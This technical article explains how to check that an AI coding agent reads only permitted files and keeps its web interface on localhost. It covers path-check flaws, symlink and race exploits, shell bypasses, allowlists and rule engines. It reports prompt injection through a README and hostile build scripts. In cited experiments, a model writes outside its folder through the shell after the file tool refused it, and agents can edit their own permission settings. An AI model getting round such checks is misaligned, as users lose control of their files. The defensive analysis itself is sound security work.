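# Automated checks that keep an AI agent inside its permitted files and its web interface on localhost

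## The two guarantees and the kinds of check

An AI agent is a language model together with a program that lets it act through tools. On a personal computer, these tools read and write files, fetch web pages and run commands. Most users of such agents use them for programming, with products such as Claude Code, Codex or Cursor. Because the computer also holds the user's letters, passwords and photographs, two limits matter. The agent should read only the files that its user gave it to work on, and if the user controls it through a web page, nobody should be able to open that page from another machine.

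A verifier is an automated check that accepts or rejects something against a stated rule. Some verifiers compare two strings of text. Others work inside the operating system's kernel, the core program through which all other programs reach files and the network. Still others probe a machine that is already running. All of them can return "accepted", but that result gives very different levels of assurance depending on the kind of verifier.

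### From the model's text to the user's files

A model on its own only produces text. Some of that text is tool calls, which have a fixed form that gives the name of a tool and its arguments, such as a request to read a certain file. The harness, the program around the model, carries out each call and returns the result to the model, which may then make another call. A session can run to hundreds of these rounds, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of 290 public reports of agents misusing files.

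With a built-in file tool, the harness's own code opens the file, so it can check every path against a policy first. With the shell tool, the harness passes a command line to the system's command interpreter, which starts other programs. Those programs open files themselves, so a policy inside the file tool can't restrict them.

What those programs may open depends on whose authority they have. On an ordinary desktop system, a new process inherits the user account of the process that started it, so the whole chain runs under one account. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) likens this to running at ring 0, the processor mode in which the kernel runs, because whatever the model outputs takes effect with the user's full authority, whether it follows the user's request or a downloaded extension. Taken literally, the comparison overstates the account's power, since an ordinary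 account cannot rewrite the kernel. But on a personal computer, that account can reach nearly everything worth protecting.

In a hypothetical case, Ana runs an agent on her laptop. The agent has permission to read /home/ana/project, and it serves a web page on port 8080 where she types her instructions. Her home folder also holds her tax returns and her SSH key, the secret file she uses to log in to other machines. The laptop is on a shared wireless network.

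### What the two limits require

> File guarantee: in every possible run, every file that the agent or a process it started reads belongs to the permitted area.

The permitted area, *A*, is the set of files and folders the agent may read. In every run, the harness and all its descendant processes read only files in *A*. Whether a read is permitted depends on the file the operating system actually opens, not the name used to open it, because a file can have several names and a name can lead to different files at different times.

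Ana's *A* cannot be the project folder alone. Even to list a directory, a process has to read the listing program and its libraries from system folders, so a workable *A* contains those too. In practice, "outside" means the rest of her home folder and whatever else on the disk is private. Zhong and colleagues found reports of sandboxes (restrictions that the operating system places on a process and its children) blocking test suites and project builds, so the boundary of *A* has to be drawn with some care. They also found that, among cases where the scope of the harm caused by agents was known, 42% reached outside the project and 13% involved secrets such as keys. Those figures include deletions and overwrites, so they do not measure forbidden reads alone.

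The network limit concerns sockets, the operating-system objects through which processes send and receive network traffic. A server binds a socket to a local address and a port (here always 8080) before it accepts connections. If the address is a loopback address, usually called "localhost", such as 127.0.0.1 or its IPv6 counterpart ::1, only programs on the same machine can connect. If it is the wildcard address, 0.0.0.0 or ::, the server listens on every network interface, including the wireless one.

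> Network guarantee: at every moment, every socket that serves the agent's interface has a loopback local address.

Both uses of "every" matter because a server may open separate sockets for IPv4 and IPv6 and bind only one correctly, and a restart after a settings change may bind them again. If the interface accepts instructions from the whole network, strangers can control Ana's account remotely unless something else stops them.

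### All runs, from a single description

Both guarantees cover all runs, including those nobody observes. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) makes this precise by defining a security policy as a predicate on sets of executions. It then identifies which policies a mechanism can enforce by monitoring a program's steps and stopping the program before it violates them. Whether an execution satisfies such a policy must depend on that execution alone. The policy must also be a safety property, meaning that any violation occurs within a finite number of steps and cannot be undone by later ones.

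Access control fits, because the bad stretch of execution ends with an attempt at a forbidden operation. Ana's file and network guarantees also fit. A single socket with the wrong address, even for a moment, violates the network guarantee.

Testing can therefore refute either guarantee with one bad run, but can't prove it with any number of good runs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the United States Air Force, made the same point about "tiger teams", groups that tried to break into a system to test it. If a team fails to break in, the security of the system is still unknown. Schneider's analysis also shows that a stricter rule always suffices. A kernel rule that confined Ana's agent to one subfolder of the project would enforce her file guarantee, but would also block a good deal of useful work.

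Neither guarantee controls where information goes. Suppose a backup program that the agent did not start copies Ana's SSH key into the project folder. If the agent then reads the copy, the key has leaked even though the file guarantee holds, because the copy is a permitted file. Schneider shows that no monitor of single executions can enforce exactly the policy that forbids any flow of information from the key to the agent. Whether information flowed depends on what the agent would have received in other executions, where the key was different. Monitors described as stopping information flow enforce some stricter rule instead.

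A monitor can examine only the run in progress. A static check examines settings, code or a proposed request without running it, so it works from a description. Schneider excludes compilers and theorem-provers from his class because they analyse a static representation of a program to deduce facts about all its possible executions. This lets a finite amount of work support a claim about every run, but only if the description matches the actual system. The source code on Ana's disk may be faultless while the installed program is last month's version. A static check can therefore establish that no run breaks the rule if the system matches the description, but showing that it matches requires separate evidence.

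### When a check acts

Sorting the checks by the moment at which they act also sorts them by what they have to work with.

| What the check examines | When it acts | With Ana's agent | What lies outside its input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | Before the start | The configuration file gives 127.0.0.1 as the address | Start-up options that override the file |
| Source code | Before the start | Every call that binds the server's socket uses a loopback address | Values that arrive only at run time |
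| A proposed request | Between the tool call and its execution | The path in a read request leads into the project folder | What a program does once an approved command has started it |
| An operation in the kernel | During the attempt | The kernel blocks any attempt by the agent's processes to open the SSH key | Operations that its rules do not cover |
| The running system | Afterwards | A second computer tries to connect to port 8080 | Runs and moments that nobody tested |

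The checks on settings, source code and requests are static. The kernel's check is enforcement, since it blocks the forbidden operation. A request check only reads the request, but if the harness then refuses to carry it out, the harness has enforced the rule for that one tool. Li and colleagues tested how far this enforcement extends in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. They found the access checks in individual tools rather than around the process, so a file write that the file tool refused could still go through the shell.

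### Sound and complete

A verifier is sound if it never accepts something that breaks the rule, and complete if it never rejects something that obeys it. A simple verifier might search Ana's settings file for the text "127.0.0.1" and accept the file if it finds it. This verifier is unsound because it accepts a file in which that address appears only in a comment while the active line gives 0.0.0.0. It is also incomplete because it rejects a file that gives ::1, another loopback address.

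A verifier can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything, but it is harder to be both. A careful author can achieve both for settings files with a small, fixed format. Nobody can for programs in general, because Rice's theorem, a result of computability theory, rules out a procedure that always gives the right answer about any non-trivial aspect of what arbitrary programs do. Sound analysers of source code therefore reject some harmless programs. *In Defense of Soundiness*, an article in Communications of the ACM, explains that a sound analysis has to model all possible executions and, to stay tractable, also models some that can never occur. If one of those impossible executions reads Ana's SSH key, the analyser rejects the program even though it is harmless.

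*AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) describes a program that intercepts each proposed tool call and allows it, denies it or asks the user. Aravind submitted 14 calls, and the program made the expected decision on 13. The other was a case of over-rejection: the program denied a command to delete a folder under /tmp when it should have asked the user, because a rule against deleting the root directory "/" matched every path that begins with a slash. Aravind counts this as a lack of precision and not a safety failure, which seems fair. But 14 calls that Aravind chose cannot show that the program is sound.

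For limits like Ana's, a wrong acceptance is worse than a wrong rejection, but the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected suggest that a check shouldn't simply be strict. Even a sound check gives no protection if its user turns it off. In 80 of the 290 reports, automatic approval was among the causes. Users had switched off the prompts rather than answer hundreds of them in a session. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could tidy up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

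### Mistakes, injected instructions and hostile code

How much a check has to withstand depends on where the forbidden read would come from. The mildest case is an honest mistake, in which the model misreads the task or widens its scope. Zhong and colleagues list a wrong action by the model among the causes of 130 of their reports. In one of these, a user asked for a file in the project and the agent searched the entire home directory. Even a check with gaps is useful against mistakes, but less than one might hope, because an agent trying to finish its task may try a second route after a refusal, without any ill intent.

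Prompt injection is text in a file, page or message that steers the agent against its user's wishes. *Securely deploying AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for people who run its agents, gives the example of a README file (the introductory note in a software project) with unusual instructions that the agent incorporates into its actions. The adversary who writes such text may know the harness's rules. Still, the attack has to make the model issue a tool call, so a check on requests can at least examine that call.

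Hostile code can get past a check on the request. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that runs an ordinary build command on a project with a malicious dependency, a piece of third-party software the project relies on. The dependency's build script reads the user's SSH key, but no tool call mentions the key, so a check on the request doesn't detect the read. A kernel rule on the key file applies to the build script as it does to any other process.

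Injection can easily lead to hostile code, because an agent with a shell can write a program and run it. A check that works only when none of the code is hostile is therefore also weak against injection, unless the agent cannot run programs. Injection appears among the causes of only 21 of the 290 reports, but that is poor evidence that it is rare, because the reports are mostly posts on GitHub and other public sites, and a stolen key is less noticeable than a deleted folder.

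All three assumptions exclude an attacker who already controls the machine. Aravind says AgentWall is not meant to defend against kernel-level attacks or malicious administrators. Anthropic notes that sandboxed processes share the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw could let them escape, and suggests a separate virtual machine as one remedy where that risk is unacceptable.

### Anderson's reference monitor

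In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), Anderson observed that the systems of the time gave limited protection against accidental violations and almost none against deliberate ones. He proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program against a list of what the user running the program is allowed to do. He set three requirements for this mechanism.

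- Nobody can tamper with it. If the programs under its control can alter it, its decisions are worth nothing.
- It is always invoked. If some group of programs may skip it, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must meet the same requirements.
- It is small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise there is no way to know that it works correctly in all cases.

Anderson applied these requirements to a commercial system, Honeywell's GCOS III. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory, but most of the operating system ran without that confinement, even when working on a user's behalf, so the mechanism was not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the mechanism would have failed another requirement, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse completely.

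The same test applies to the defences around Ana's agent. An instruction in the prompt to stay inside the project folder fails every part of it, as Li and colleagues argue, because the model may not follow the instruction, injected text can override it, and nobody can verify what a neural network will do with it. A path check in the file tool is better, but it is not always invoked because the agent can bypass it by using the shell. For the network guarantee, a check must mediate the call that binds a socket, which a check of the settings file does not do.

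Li and colleagues rate sandboxes on the host machine as meeting all three requirements, which is generous on the last, verifiability. They take "verifiable" to mean that one can check the policy in advance, but Anderson asked for a mechanism small enough to analyse completely, and an ordinary desktop kernel is many times the size of the one he rejected. Li and colleagues do cite one real kernel, seL4, that shows his standard is achievable, but Ana's laptop does not run it.

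## Deciding whether a path lies inside the permitted area

When Ana's agent asks its file tool for /home/ana/project/notes.txt, the harness receives a string and has to decide whether the file it refers to is in *A*. The system folders in *A* are mainly for the programs the agent starts, so the file tool's path check only has to determine whether the file is in /home/ana/project. Some harnesses have done this by comparing the text of the two paths.

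The kernel finds a file through path resolution, which follows the path one name at a time rather than comparing text. It starts at the root folder, or at the process's current folder if the path has no leading slash, and looks up the first name there. It then looks up the next name in whatever folder the first one led to, and continues until it reaches a file. Most of the errors below come from checks that predict the result wrongly, or that predict it correctly but too early.

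### Comparing the text

The simplest check accepts any path that begins with /home/ana/project. It also accepts /home/ana/project-old/passwords.txt, because the first 17 characters are the same.

The reference filesystem server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools, had this prefix flaw until July 2025. OSV's *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, rates its severity 7.3 out of 10. In an example reported in Cyber Security News' *Anthropic’s MCP Server Vulnerability*, the permitted folder was allow_dir, and the server also opened allow_dir_sensitive_credentials. Beber's *EscapeRoute* presents this flaw together with a second one, which involved symbolic links. The prefix flaw can expose files even without an attacker, because people often name an old copy of a folder by adding to the end of its name, and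 an agent looking for a missing file could open that copy by mistake.

Adding a slash to the end of the permitted prefix excludes project-old, but not /home/ana/project/../taxes/2025.pdf. The component ".." means the parent folder, so the kernel enters the project and then leaves it. A check can handle this by first deleting each ".." in the path's text, together with the component before it. That gives /home/ana/taxes/2025.pdf, which the check rejects. GitLab's database of security advisories lists several flaws of this type in OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. Up to version 2026.2.9, OpenClaw built the paths of its session transcripts from a session identifier without checking that the result stayed in the sessions folder. An identifier containing ".." could therefore lead to files outside that folder, although an attacker had to log in to OpenClaw's gateway first.

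Editing the text is also unreliable, because it assumes that a folder's parent is the folder before it in the path. Suppose project/data is a symbolic link to /home/ana/archive/2025. As text, project/data/../index.txt shortens to project/index.txt, which is inside the project. But the kernel follows the link before it handles the "..", so it opens /home/ana/archive/index.txt.

### What a request's arguments leave out

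A symbolic link can defeat a text comparison even if the path contains no "..". If project/notes.txt links to Ana's SSH key, the path in the request looks ordinary.

Zeph, an open-source agent written in Rust, has a verifier that examines tool calls before the harness runs them. According to a comment in its source code, docs.rs' *verifier.rs* (2026), verifiers of this type "inspect arguments only — no I/O needed". I/O (input and output) here would include reading the disk.

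One part of the Zeph verifier blocks the destructive shell commands it recognises, such as recursive deletions, unless the user has listed paths where they are allowed. It resolves "." and ".." in the text of each path in the command, then tests whether the result starts with an allowed path. One of the project's tests confirms that, with /tmp/build allowed, the verifier blocks a deletion of /tmp/build/../../etc. But the comparison is again a string prefix test, so /tmp/build-old counts as part of /tmp/build.

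Another part of Zeph scans the arguments of tool calls, including file paths. It blocks any argument that contains "../" or matches a list of sensitive names, such as id_rsa, a common name for an SSH key. It doesn't check whether a path is inside the permitted area. It therefore allows Ana's tax return, which matches nothing on the list, and blocks project/src/../README.md, which is harmless. Zeph may limit its file tools in other ways, but this part alone is neither sound nor complete as a check of the file guarantee.

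No rule that checks only the text of a path can detect whether the path is a link to a file outside the permitted area. Suppose an agent requests /home/ana/project/notes.txt on two laptops, and the path is an ordinary file on one but a link to the SSH key on the other. A verifier that checks only the arguments gets the same input both times, so it must either accept both requests, which is unsound because one exposes the key, or reject both, including the harmless one. Since any name in the project could be such a link, the verifier can be sound only by rejecting every path.

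The check can still be worth having because it is fast and catches careless requests and crude injections. The comments in Zeph's source describe its benefits in roughly the same way.

### When a person approves the name

A user who answers an approval prompt is in the same position as Zeph's verifier if the prompt shows only the requested path. *GhostApproval*, a July 2026 report by the security company Wiz, describes tests of six coding assistants: Amazon Q Developer, Claude Code, Augment, Cursor, Google Antigravity and Windsurf. The test projects contained a symbolic link with a harmless name that pointed to a file outside the project. All six followed such links.

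Cursor, Antigravity and Claude Code showed the user the link's name but not its target. Claude Code's model had already identified the target in its reasoning. Amazon Q and Windsurf wrote to the target before the user could respond, so their buttons could only undo the change.

Those cases were writes, but Augment also broke the file guarantee directly with a read. It followed a link to a file of fake cloud credentials outside the project and showed the contents in the chat without prompting the user.

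Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed the flaw. When Wiz published, Augment and Windsurf had acknowledged the reports but had not released fixes. Anthropic declined to treat the behaviour as a vulnerability, saying the user had agreed to trust the folder at the start of the session and had then approved the edit. It later told Wiz that a warning about links had shipped in version 2.1.32, nine days before it received the report. But Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as the one it tested and describes the warning as present from version 2.1.173, so the two accounts are inconsistent without further explanation.

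Anthropic reasonably argues that no prompt can protect a user who approves everything. But even a careful user can judge only what the prompt shows, and in these tests it showed the wrong file. Wiz recommends that the harness resolve links before displaying the prompt, warn clearly if the real target is outside the project, and write nothing until the user agrees.

### Resolving the path, then comparing components

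A path check therefore has to read the disk. On Unix-like systems, it usually calls the library function realpath, which follows every link and every ".." in the same order as the kernel and returns a path that contains neither. For the notes.txt that links to Ana's SSH key, realpath returns the key's path in /home/ana/.ssh, and the check rejects the request.

The check has to resolve the permitted folder's path as well. On macOS, for example, /tmp is a link to /private/tmp. If Ana had given the agent /tmp/work, a check that resolved only the requested paths would compare /private/tmp/work/notes.txt with /tmp/work and reject every request.

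The second flaw in the MCP filesystem server occurred at this stage. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025), earlier versions could give access to unintended files through symbolic links inside the allowed folders. Release 2025.7.1 fixed both flaws.

Even after resolution, a string prefix is the wrong comparison, since a link in the project may lead into project-old. The check should instead split both paths at the slashes and compare whole components. If *r(p)* is the list of components in the resolved form of path *p*, and *F* is the permitted folder, then:

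> Accept *p* only if *r(F)* is an initial segment of *r(p)*.

For Ana, *r(F)* is (home, ana, project). The list for a file in project-old begins (home, ana, project-old), which differs in the third component. The check must resolve paths before comparing their components, because comparing unresolved paths tests only their text and does not establish which file they lead to.

### Files that do not exist yet

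Reading a missing file returns nothing, but the same check often serves the tool that writes files, and a new file has no path to resolve yet. If the check falls back on the path's text when resolution fails, the earlier errors return. Suppose project/reports is a link to /home/ana/letters and the agent asks to create project/reports/summary.txt. The path as written is inside the project, but the new file would be created in /home/ana/letters.

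*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) gives a better procedure as part of ZTAC, a prototype that confines coding agents. The check resolves the part of the path that exists, appends the remaining components exactly as written, and rejects the path if any of those components is "..". In Ana's case, the existing part resolves to /home/ana/letters, so the check rejects the request.

A path check can miss a link whose target does not exist. Many functions that test whether a file exists follow the link and return false because the target is missing. A check that relies on them treats the link as an unused name, and a write through it creates the target outside the project. Commey's file tool avoids this by writing to a temporary file in the right folder and then renaming it over the requested name, which replaces a link instead of following it.

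### Letter case

By default, macOS treats .env and .ENV as the same name, whereas Linux normally treats them as different names. This matters when the permitted area has exceptions. Suppose Ana excludes project/.env from *A* because it holds a database password. On a Mac, a case-sensitive check does not match a request for project/.ENV to that exclusion, so it allows the request and the kernel opens .env.

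For files that exist, resolution handles differences in capitalization, because realpath on macOS returns each name as it is capitalized on disk. The name of a file that does not exist yet keeps the capitalization used in the request. Commey found that a request to create .VSCODE/tasks.json matched none of the rules in his own prototype, although a code editor would later open the file as .vscode/tasks.json and run the tasks in it. He changed the rules to ignore case.

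A check can safely ignore case when matching exclusions, where the worst result is an unnecessary rejection, but not when matching the permitted folder. On Linux, /home/ana/project and /home/ana/Project can be separate folders, and a check that ignores case would accept files in both when only one is permitted. Zeph's verifier has this problem because it converts both the command and the allowed paths to lower case before comparing them. It also replaces some unusual characters with ordinary ones that look like them. This helps it recognise disguised commands, but the path it compares may not be the path the kernel will open.

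### Hard links

Resolving a path does not reveal hard links. On Unix-like systems, each file has an inode, which records the file's owner, size and the location of its contents, but not its name. Folders store the names, and each folder entry pairs a name with an inode number. A hard link is another entry with the same inode number.

If project/copy.txt is a hard link to Ana's SSH key, resolution correctly returns /home/ana/project/copy.txt, because both names refer directly to the same file and neither is the original. The path check accepts this result, so the agent reads the key.

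The inode holds a count of the file's names, so a check can detect that another name exists, but it would have to search the file system to find out where. Commey's prototype skips that search and asks the user for approval when the agent tries to read an ordinary file with more than one name. This produces some false alarms, because Git creates hard links when it copies a repository from another folder on the same disk.

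Git repositories can store symbolic links but not hard links, so downloading a project through Git cannot introduce a hard link. A program running under Ana's account can still create one. It could also move the key into the project, where the key would have a link count of one and, like the backup program's copy, be a permitted file.

### A change between the check and the use

A harness may resolve the path correctly, compare the components and then pass the path to an ordinary open call. The kernel then resolves the path again, and the disk may have changed since the check. If project/data was a real folder during the check but is a link to /home/ana/.ssh by the time of the open call, the kernel follows the link even though the path correctly passed the check.

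This is a check-to-use race. The gap between the check and the use may be very short, but a process that keeps swapping the folder for a link needs to succeed only once. An accident is unlikely to cause such a swap, but hostile code could. So could an agent following injected instructions, because, as Commey points out, it can ask for a program that keeps changing the folder after the request has finished.

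OpenClaw had this error in more than one place. According to OSV's *GHSA-9p3r-hh9g-5cmg* (2026), versions up to 2026.3.28 checked the path of a file in a remote sandbox and then read the file in a separate step. The maintainers fixed this in version 2026.3.31, but version 2026.4.21 still had the same class of error in the code that handles files for OpenClaw's OpenShell sandbox. OSV's *GHSA-wppj-c6mr-83jj* (2026), also known as CVE-2026-44112, describes a flaw that could redirect a write outside the intended folder. OSV's *GHSA-5h3g-6xhh-rg6p* (2026) describes a companion flaw that could redirect a read outside that folder, which is the case the file guarantee forbids. Version 2026.4.22 fixed both.

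Published severity scores don't help much in judging this class of error. The advisory for CVE-2026-44112 rates it 5.3 out of 10 (medium), on the assumption that an attack is difficult and harms only file integrity. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-44112* (2026), the entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates it 9.6 (critical). The maintainers had themselves rated the earlier read race as critical.

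For reads, the OpenShell repair makes the program open the file before checking it, instead of after. Where the system supports it, the program opens the file without following a link. It then checks that the opened file lies under the permitted root and rejects unsafe links of both kinds before returning any contents. This works because an open call returns a handle, which stays attached to the same file even if another process renames or replaces the path. A write needs more checking beforehand because opening a file for writing can empty it. The repaired write code therefore checks the target and refuses unsafe links, including those among the parent folders, before it writes.

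### Walking to the file

Commey's prototype checks a path before opening it, then walks the path without ever giving the kernel the whole path to resolve again. It handles a read as follows.

1. Resolve the requested path, confirm that the result is in the permitted folder, and apply any exclusions. Record the file's device number and inode number, which together identify it independently of its name, and check its count of hard links.
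2. Open the permitted folder and keep the handle.
3. Starting from that handle, open the next component of the resolved path and refuse it if it is a symbolic link. Repeat from the folder just opened until the file is reached.
4. Compare the device and inode numbers of the open file with the recorded ones, and stop if they differ.
5. Read from the open handle, not from the path.

Legitimate links inside the project still work because the first step has already replaced them with their targets. A link found during the walk must have appeared since the check, so the harness can safely refuse it.

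The walk has to examine every component of the path because O_NOFOLLOW, the standard option for refusing links, applies only to the last one. An early version of Commey's prototype relied on this option for the whole path, so a folder higher up could be replaced with a link undetected. In his trials, such a swap succeeded ten times out of ten when he removed both the walk and a separate ban on background processes.

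Comparing the file's identity catches swaps that involve no links. Suppose the harness checks notes.txt and finds it harmless, but another process then renames the excluded .env to notes.txt. The path still contains only ordinary folders and an ordinary file, so the walk finds nothing wrong. The read fails because the file's inode number differs from that of the file the harness checked.

### The kernel's version

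Since version 5.6, Linux has had a system call, openat2, that can resolve a path and check that it stays inside a folder in a single operation. According to its manual page, *openat2(2)*, the call is mainly meant to let trusted programs restrict how the kernel resolves untrusted paths. The program supplies a handle to a folder, a path, and flags that control resolution. With the flag RESOLVE_BENEATH, the call succeeds only if every step of the resolution stays beneath that folder.

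Ana's harness would open /home/ana/project once and pass each request as a path relative to it. The kernel returns a handle to notes.txt if it is an ordinary file, or an error if the path leads outside through ".." or a link. The same operation checks the path and opens the file, so there is no gap between the check and the use, and for this tool the check becomes enforcement rather than static analysis.

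The call rejects some harmless requests. Relative links that stay inside the folder work, but absolute links fail even when their target is inside. If Ana has a link called latest that points to /home/ana/project/build, the agent cannot open it with this call. The call also returns an error, EAGAIN, when the kernel could not make sure that a ".." stayed inside, perhaps because another process was moving folders at the time. The program may try again, but it must not fall back on an ordinary open call, which would remove the protection when something suspicious may be happening.

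Other flags block other ways out of the folder. RESOLVE_NO_XDEV blocks paths that cross mount points, including bind mounts, which make an existing folder appear at a second place in the file tree. Without this flag, a bind mount of Ana's letters inside the project would pass the check, much as a hard link does. RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS blocks special link-like entries, mostly in the /proc folder, that can lead to files another process has open. RESOLVE_BENEATH currently blocks these too, but that may change, so the manual page advises programs to set RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS explicitly. RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS blocks symbolic links anywhere in the path. The manual page warns against using it indiscriminately, since symbolic links are common and programs that depend on them would fail.

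None of these flags detects hard links or enforces Ana's exclusion of .env, so the harness still has to check the open handle for both before it reads anything.

Even kernel developers have got this wrong. FreeBSD, another Unix-like system, had an earlier option for the same purpose, but according to the Linux manual page, a bug made it "effectively insecure". FreeBSD 13 replaced it with one that works like the Linux flag. A hand-written walk is therefore easy to get subtly wrong, although it may be necessary on systems without such a call.

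### What a correct path check proves

A path check protects only the file access that goes through it. One entry in GitLab's list describes an OpenClaw function that turned certain text in the agent's output into media attachments and accepted any path on the disk. Even a perfect check in the file-reading tool would not have helped, because the function did not use that tool.

When the check accepts a path, this proves that the request reaches a permitted file, provided the check resolves the path as the kernel does, compares whole path components, handles hard links and exclusions, and reads from the file handle it has verified. The proof covers only that request, made through that tool.

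## Checking commands and code before they run

Ana's file tool receives a path as an argument, so its check can examine that path directly. The shell tool receives a command line, which may not name the files the command will open. A verifier for the shell therefore has to work out those paths first, and for many commands it can't do that without running them.

### Three commands in Ana's folder

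Suppose the agent is working in /home/ana/project and proposes one of these commands:

1. `cat notes.txt`
2. `cat "$DRAFT" reports/*.txt`
3. `python3 summarize.py`

The program cat prints the contents of files, and the first command names its file outright. To find that name, the verifier has to split the line into words as the shell would, and it needs a rule that cat treats its plain arguments as file names. Each program needs its own rule, because grep, for example, normally treats its first plain argument as text to search for. The verifier also needs the current folder, because notes.txt means a different file if an earlier command changed folders. It can then resolve the path and compare components, as the file tool does. But a check-to-use race remains, because cat opens the file by name after the check.

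In the second command, the shell replaces `$DRAFT` with the value of a variable, and `reports/*.txt` with the names of all matching files, before it starts cat. The verifier can handle the wildcard by listing the reports folder and checking every match, but the result is valid only until another process adds a file. The variable is harder to check because its value is in the shell's memory, where an earlier command or a start-up file may have put it. The same text can therefore refer to the project's draft in one session and Ana's tax return in another. Shells also allow command substitution, which runs one command and inserts its output into another. The verifier would have to run the inner command to know what the outer one will open.

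A cautious verifier rejects anything it can't expand. Li and colleagues found that Gemini CLI's filter on command substitution stopped an agent from rewriting its own session record. The filter blocked the command only because it used command substitution, and nothing protected the record itself.

The third command names only a script. The files it opens depend on the script's code, the libraries it loads, its settings and any programs it starts. If summarize.py reads /home/ana/taxes/2025.pdf, the command line doesn't show it. The verifier can read the script, but analysing a program is much harder than analysing a command. This problem is common because running tests and builds is a large part of what a coding agent does.

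### Approving a program by name

Many harnesses avoid most of this analysis by using an allowlist, a list of commands that the agent may run without asking. An entry usually gives a program's name or the first few words of a command. Some harnesses instead list forbidden commands, which is weaker because the agent can usually do the same thing in several ways. For example, Li and colleagues point out that a rule against the deletion program rm doesn't match a line of Python that deletes the same file.

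An allowlist entry permits everything the named program can do, which may include running other programs. Some file-search programs can run another program on each result. Version-control programs can start helper programs named in a project's configuration, and a build tool runs whatever the project's build file contains. If Ana approves the build tool, she also approves everything in the build file, including later changes, and the agent can usually edit that file.

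The fix is to approve specific options as well as the program's name, and to make the program ignore the project's configuration. Each allowlist entry then has to describe how one program behaves, and somebody has to write that description correctly and update it when a new version adds an option. This is feasible for cat but close to hopeless for a build tool, because its purpose is to run arbitrary code.

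The allowlist also needs protection. Li and colleagues had Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI try to write to their own settings files. All three could do so when their permission checks were off, and Gemini CLI could also in the mode that approves file edits automatically. The experiment did not establish whether the programs would then follow the changed settings. Even so, an allowlist in a file that the agent can write to fails Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be tamper-proof.

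### Prempti's rules on tool calls

Falco is an open-source program that monitors running systems for suspicious operations. In May 2026, its developers introduced Prempti, an experimental project that applies Falco's rules to the tool calls of coding agents. According to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Falco, a hook in the harness sends each tool call to Falco's rule engine before the call runs. The rules can use the tool's name, the text of a shell command, the path given to a file tool and the agent's current folder. The engine returns one of three verdicts: allow the call, deny it and tell the agent why, or ask the user.

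Prempti has a monitor mode, which only logs what the rules match, and a guardrails mode, which enforces the verdicts. CNCF recommends running a few sessions in monitor mode first, so that users can see what their agent touches and adjust the rules.

One of Prempti's default rules logs file access outside the session's project folder and prompts the user about it. A separate set of rules denies access to sensitive places such as /etc, the .ssh folder and .env files. If Ana's agent used its file tool to request her tax return, she would get a prompt, but Prempti would deny a request for her SSH key without prompting her.

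Users can make the folder rule stricter. Falco's *Introducing Prempti* suggests asking Claude Code to write a rule from the request "Deny any read outside the working directory". Such a rule would cover less than the request implies, because Prempti intercepts the tool calls that the agent declares, not the operations that follow. For the third of Ana's commands, the rule can check only the text `python3 summarize.py` and the current folder, not which files the script reads. Falco's developers acknowledge this limit with the example of an agent that compiles a malicious program and runs it. Prempti receives the two commands but no information about what the program does. CNCF calls Prempti a complement to sandboxing, not a replacement.

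It is hard to check commands by matching their text. Another published rule, for example, is meant to block commands that feed downloaded or generated text straight into a shell, which would execute it. The rule searches for seven fragments, including "| bash" and "| sh". But "| sh" also occurs in "| sha256sum", which sends data to a program that computes a checksum, so the rule as published would block that harmless command too. It would also miss commands that use other shells, because the fragments cover only three. It would still catch the most common form of this dangerous practice.

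### A limit in the file tool and a shell beside it

The settings-file test was one of thirteen experiments that Li and colleagues ran on the three coding agents. Another tested whether a limit on the file tool also applies to the shell. Each run started in a fresh container, an isolated environment with its own files, and had no internet access. All three agents used the same model, gpt-6.1-sol, and ran without a user present.

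The researchers tested three permission modes. The default mode restricts the agent or requires approval, the edits mode approves file edits automatically, and the bypass mode skips approval. In some runs, a script replaced the model and issued fixed tool calls, which showed whether the harness would block an action regardless of what a model might choose. In others, the real model chose the actions, and the researchers repeated each of these runs five times. They judged the results by inspecting the container afterwards because a tool's output could be wrong, as when one tool printed "deleted" for a command the harness had refused.

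The scripted runs tried to write a marker file outside the project folder using the file tool, a shell command, a symbolic link and a path containing "..". In bypass mode, Gemini CLI's file tool blocked writes outside the folder, even through a link or "..", while the file tools of Claude Code and Codex CLI allowed them. A shell command wrote outside the folder under all three.

In all five runs with Gemini CLI, the real model wrote the file through the shell without any injected instructions. In four of them, it did so after the file tool had refused. Five runs are a small sample, and the researchers calculate that five successes out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as 57%. But even one such run shows that the file tool's limit does not confine the agent.

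In the other two modes, Codex CLI's kernel sandbox and Claude Code's approval prompt prevented the write. These results don't fully support the claim in an appendix to the paper that none of the three programs' checks applies once the agent uses a shell command. An open shell in bypass mode is also not very surprising, because a user who chooses that mode has asked for fewer checks. Gemini CLI's case is more worrying, because a user who sees its file tool refuse a path could easily conclude that the agent cannot reach that path.

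This experiment tested writing outside the folder, so it did not directly test Ana's file guarantee, which is about reading. But a shell command bypasses the file tool's check for reads as well. In another experiment, under each of the three programs, a process could read the environment variables of another process belonging to the same user. These variables can include secrets such as access keys, and Linux exposes them as files outside any project folder.

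Network requests followed the same pattern. The web-fetching tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked which machine they were about to contact, but in all three programs a shell command reached an internal machine.

### When a second model judges the command

Claude Code and Codex CLI can also have a model review an action before the harness carries it out. This reviewer can interpret commands that are not on any list. Li and colleagues tested what happens when the reviewer fails by replacing its verdict with an empty or malformed reply, an error or a dropped connection. Both programs blocked the action every time, but only after retrying for one to three minutes. When the model was working, Codex CLI's reviewer approved 30 of 30 harmless actions and Claude Code's approved 14 of 15.

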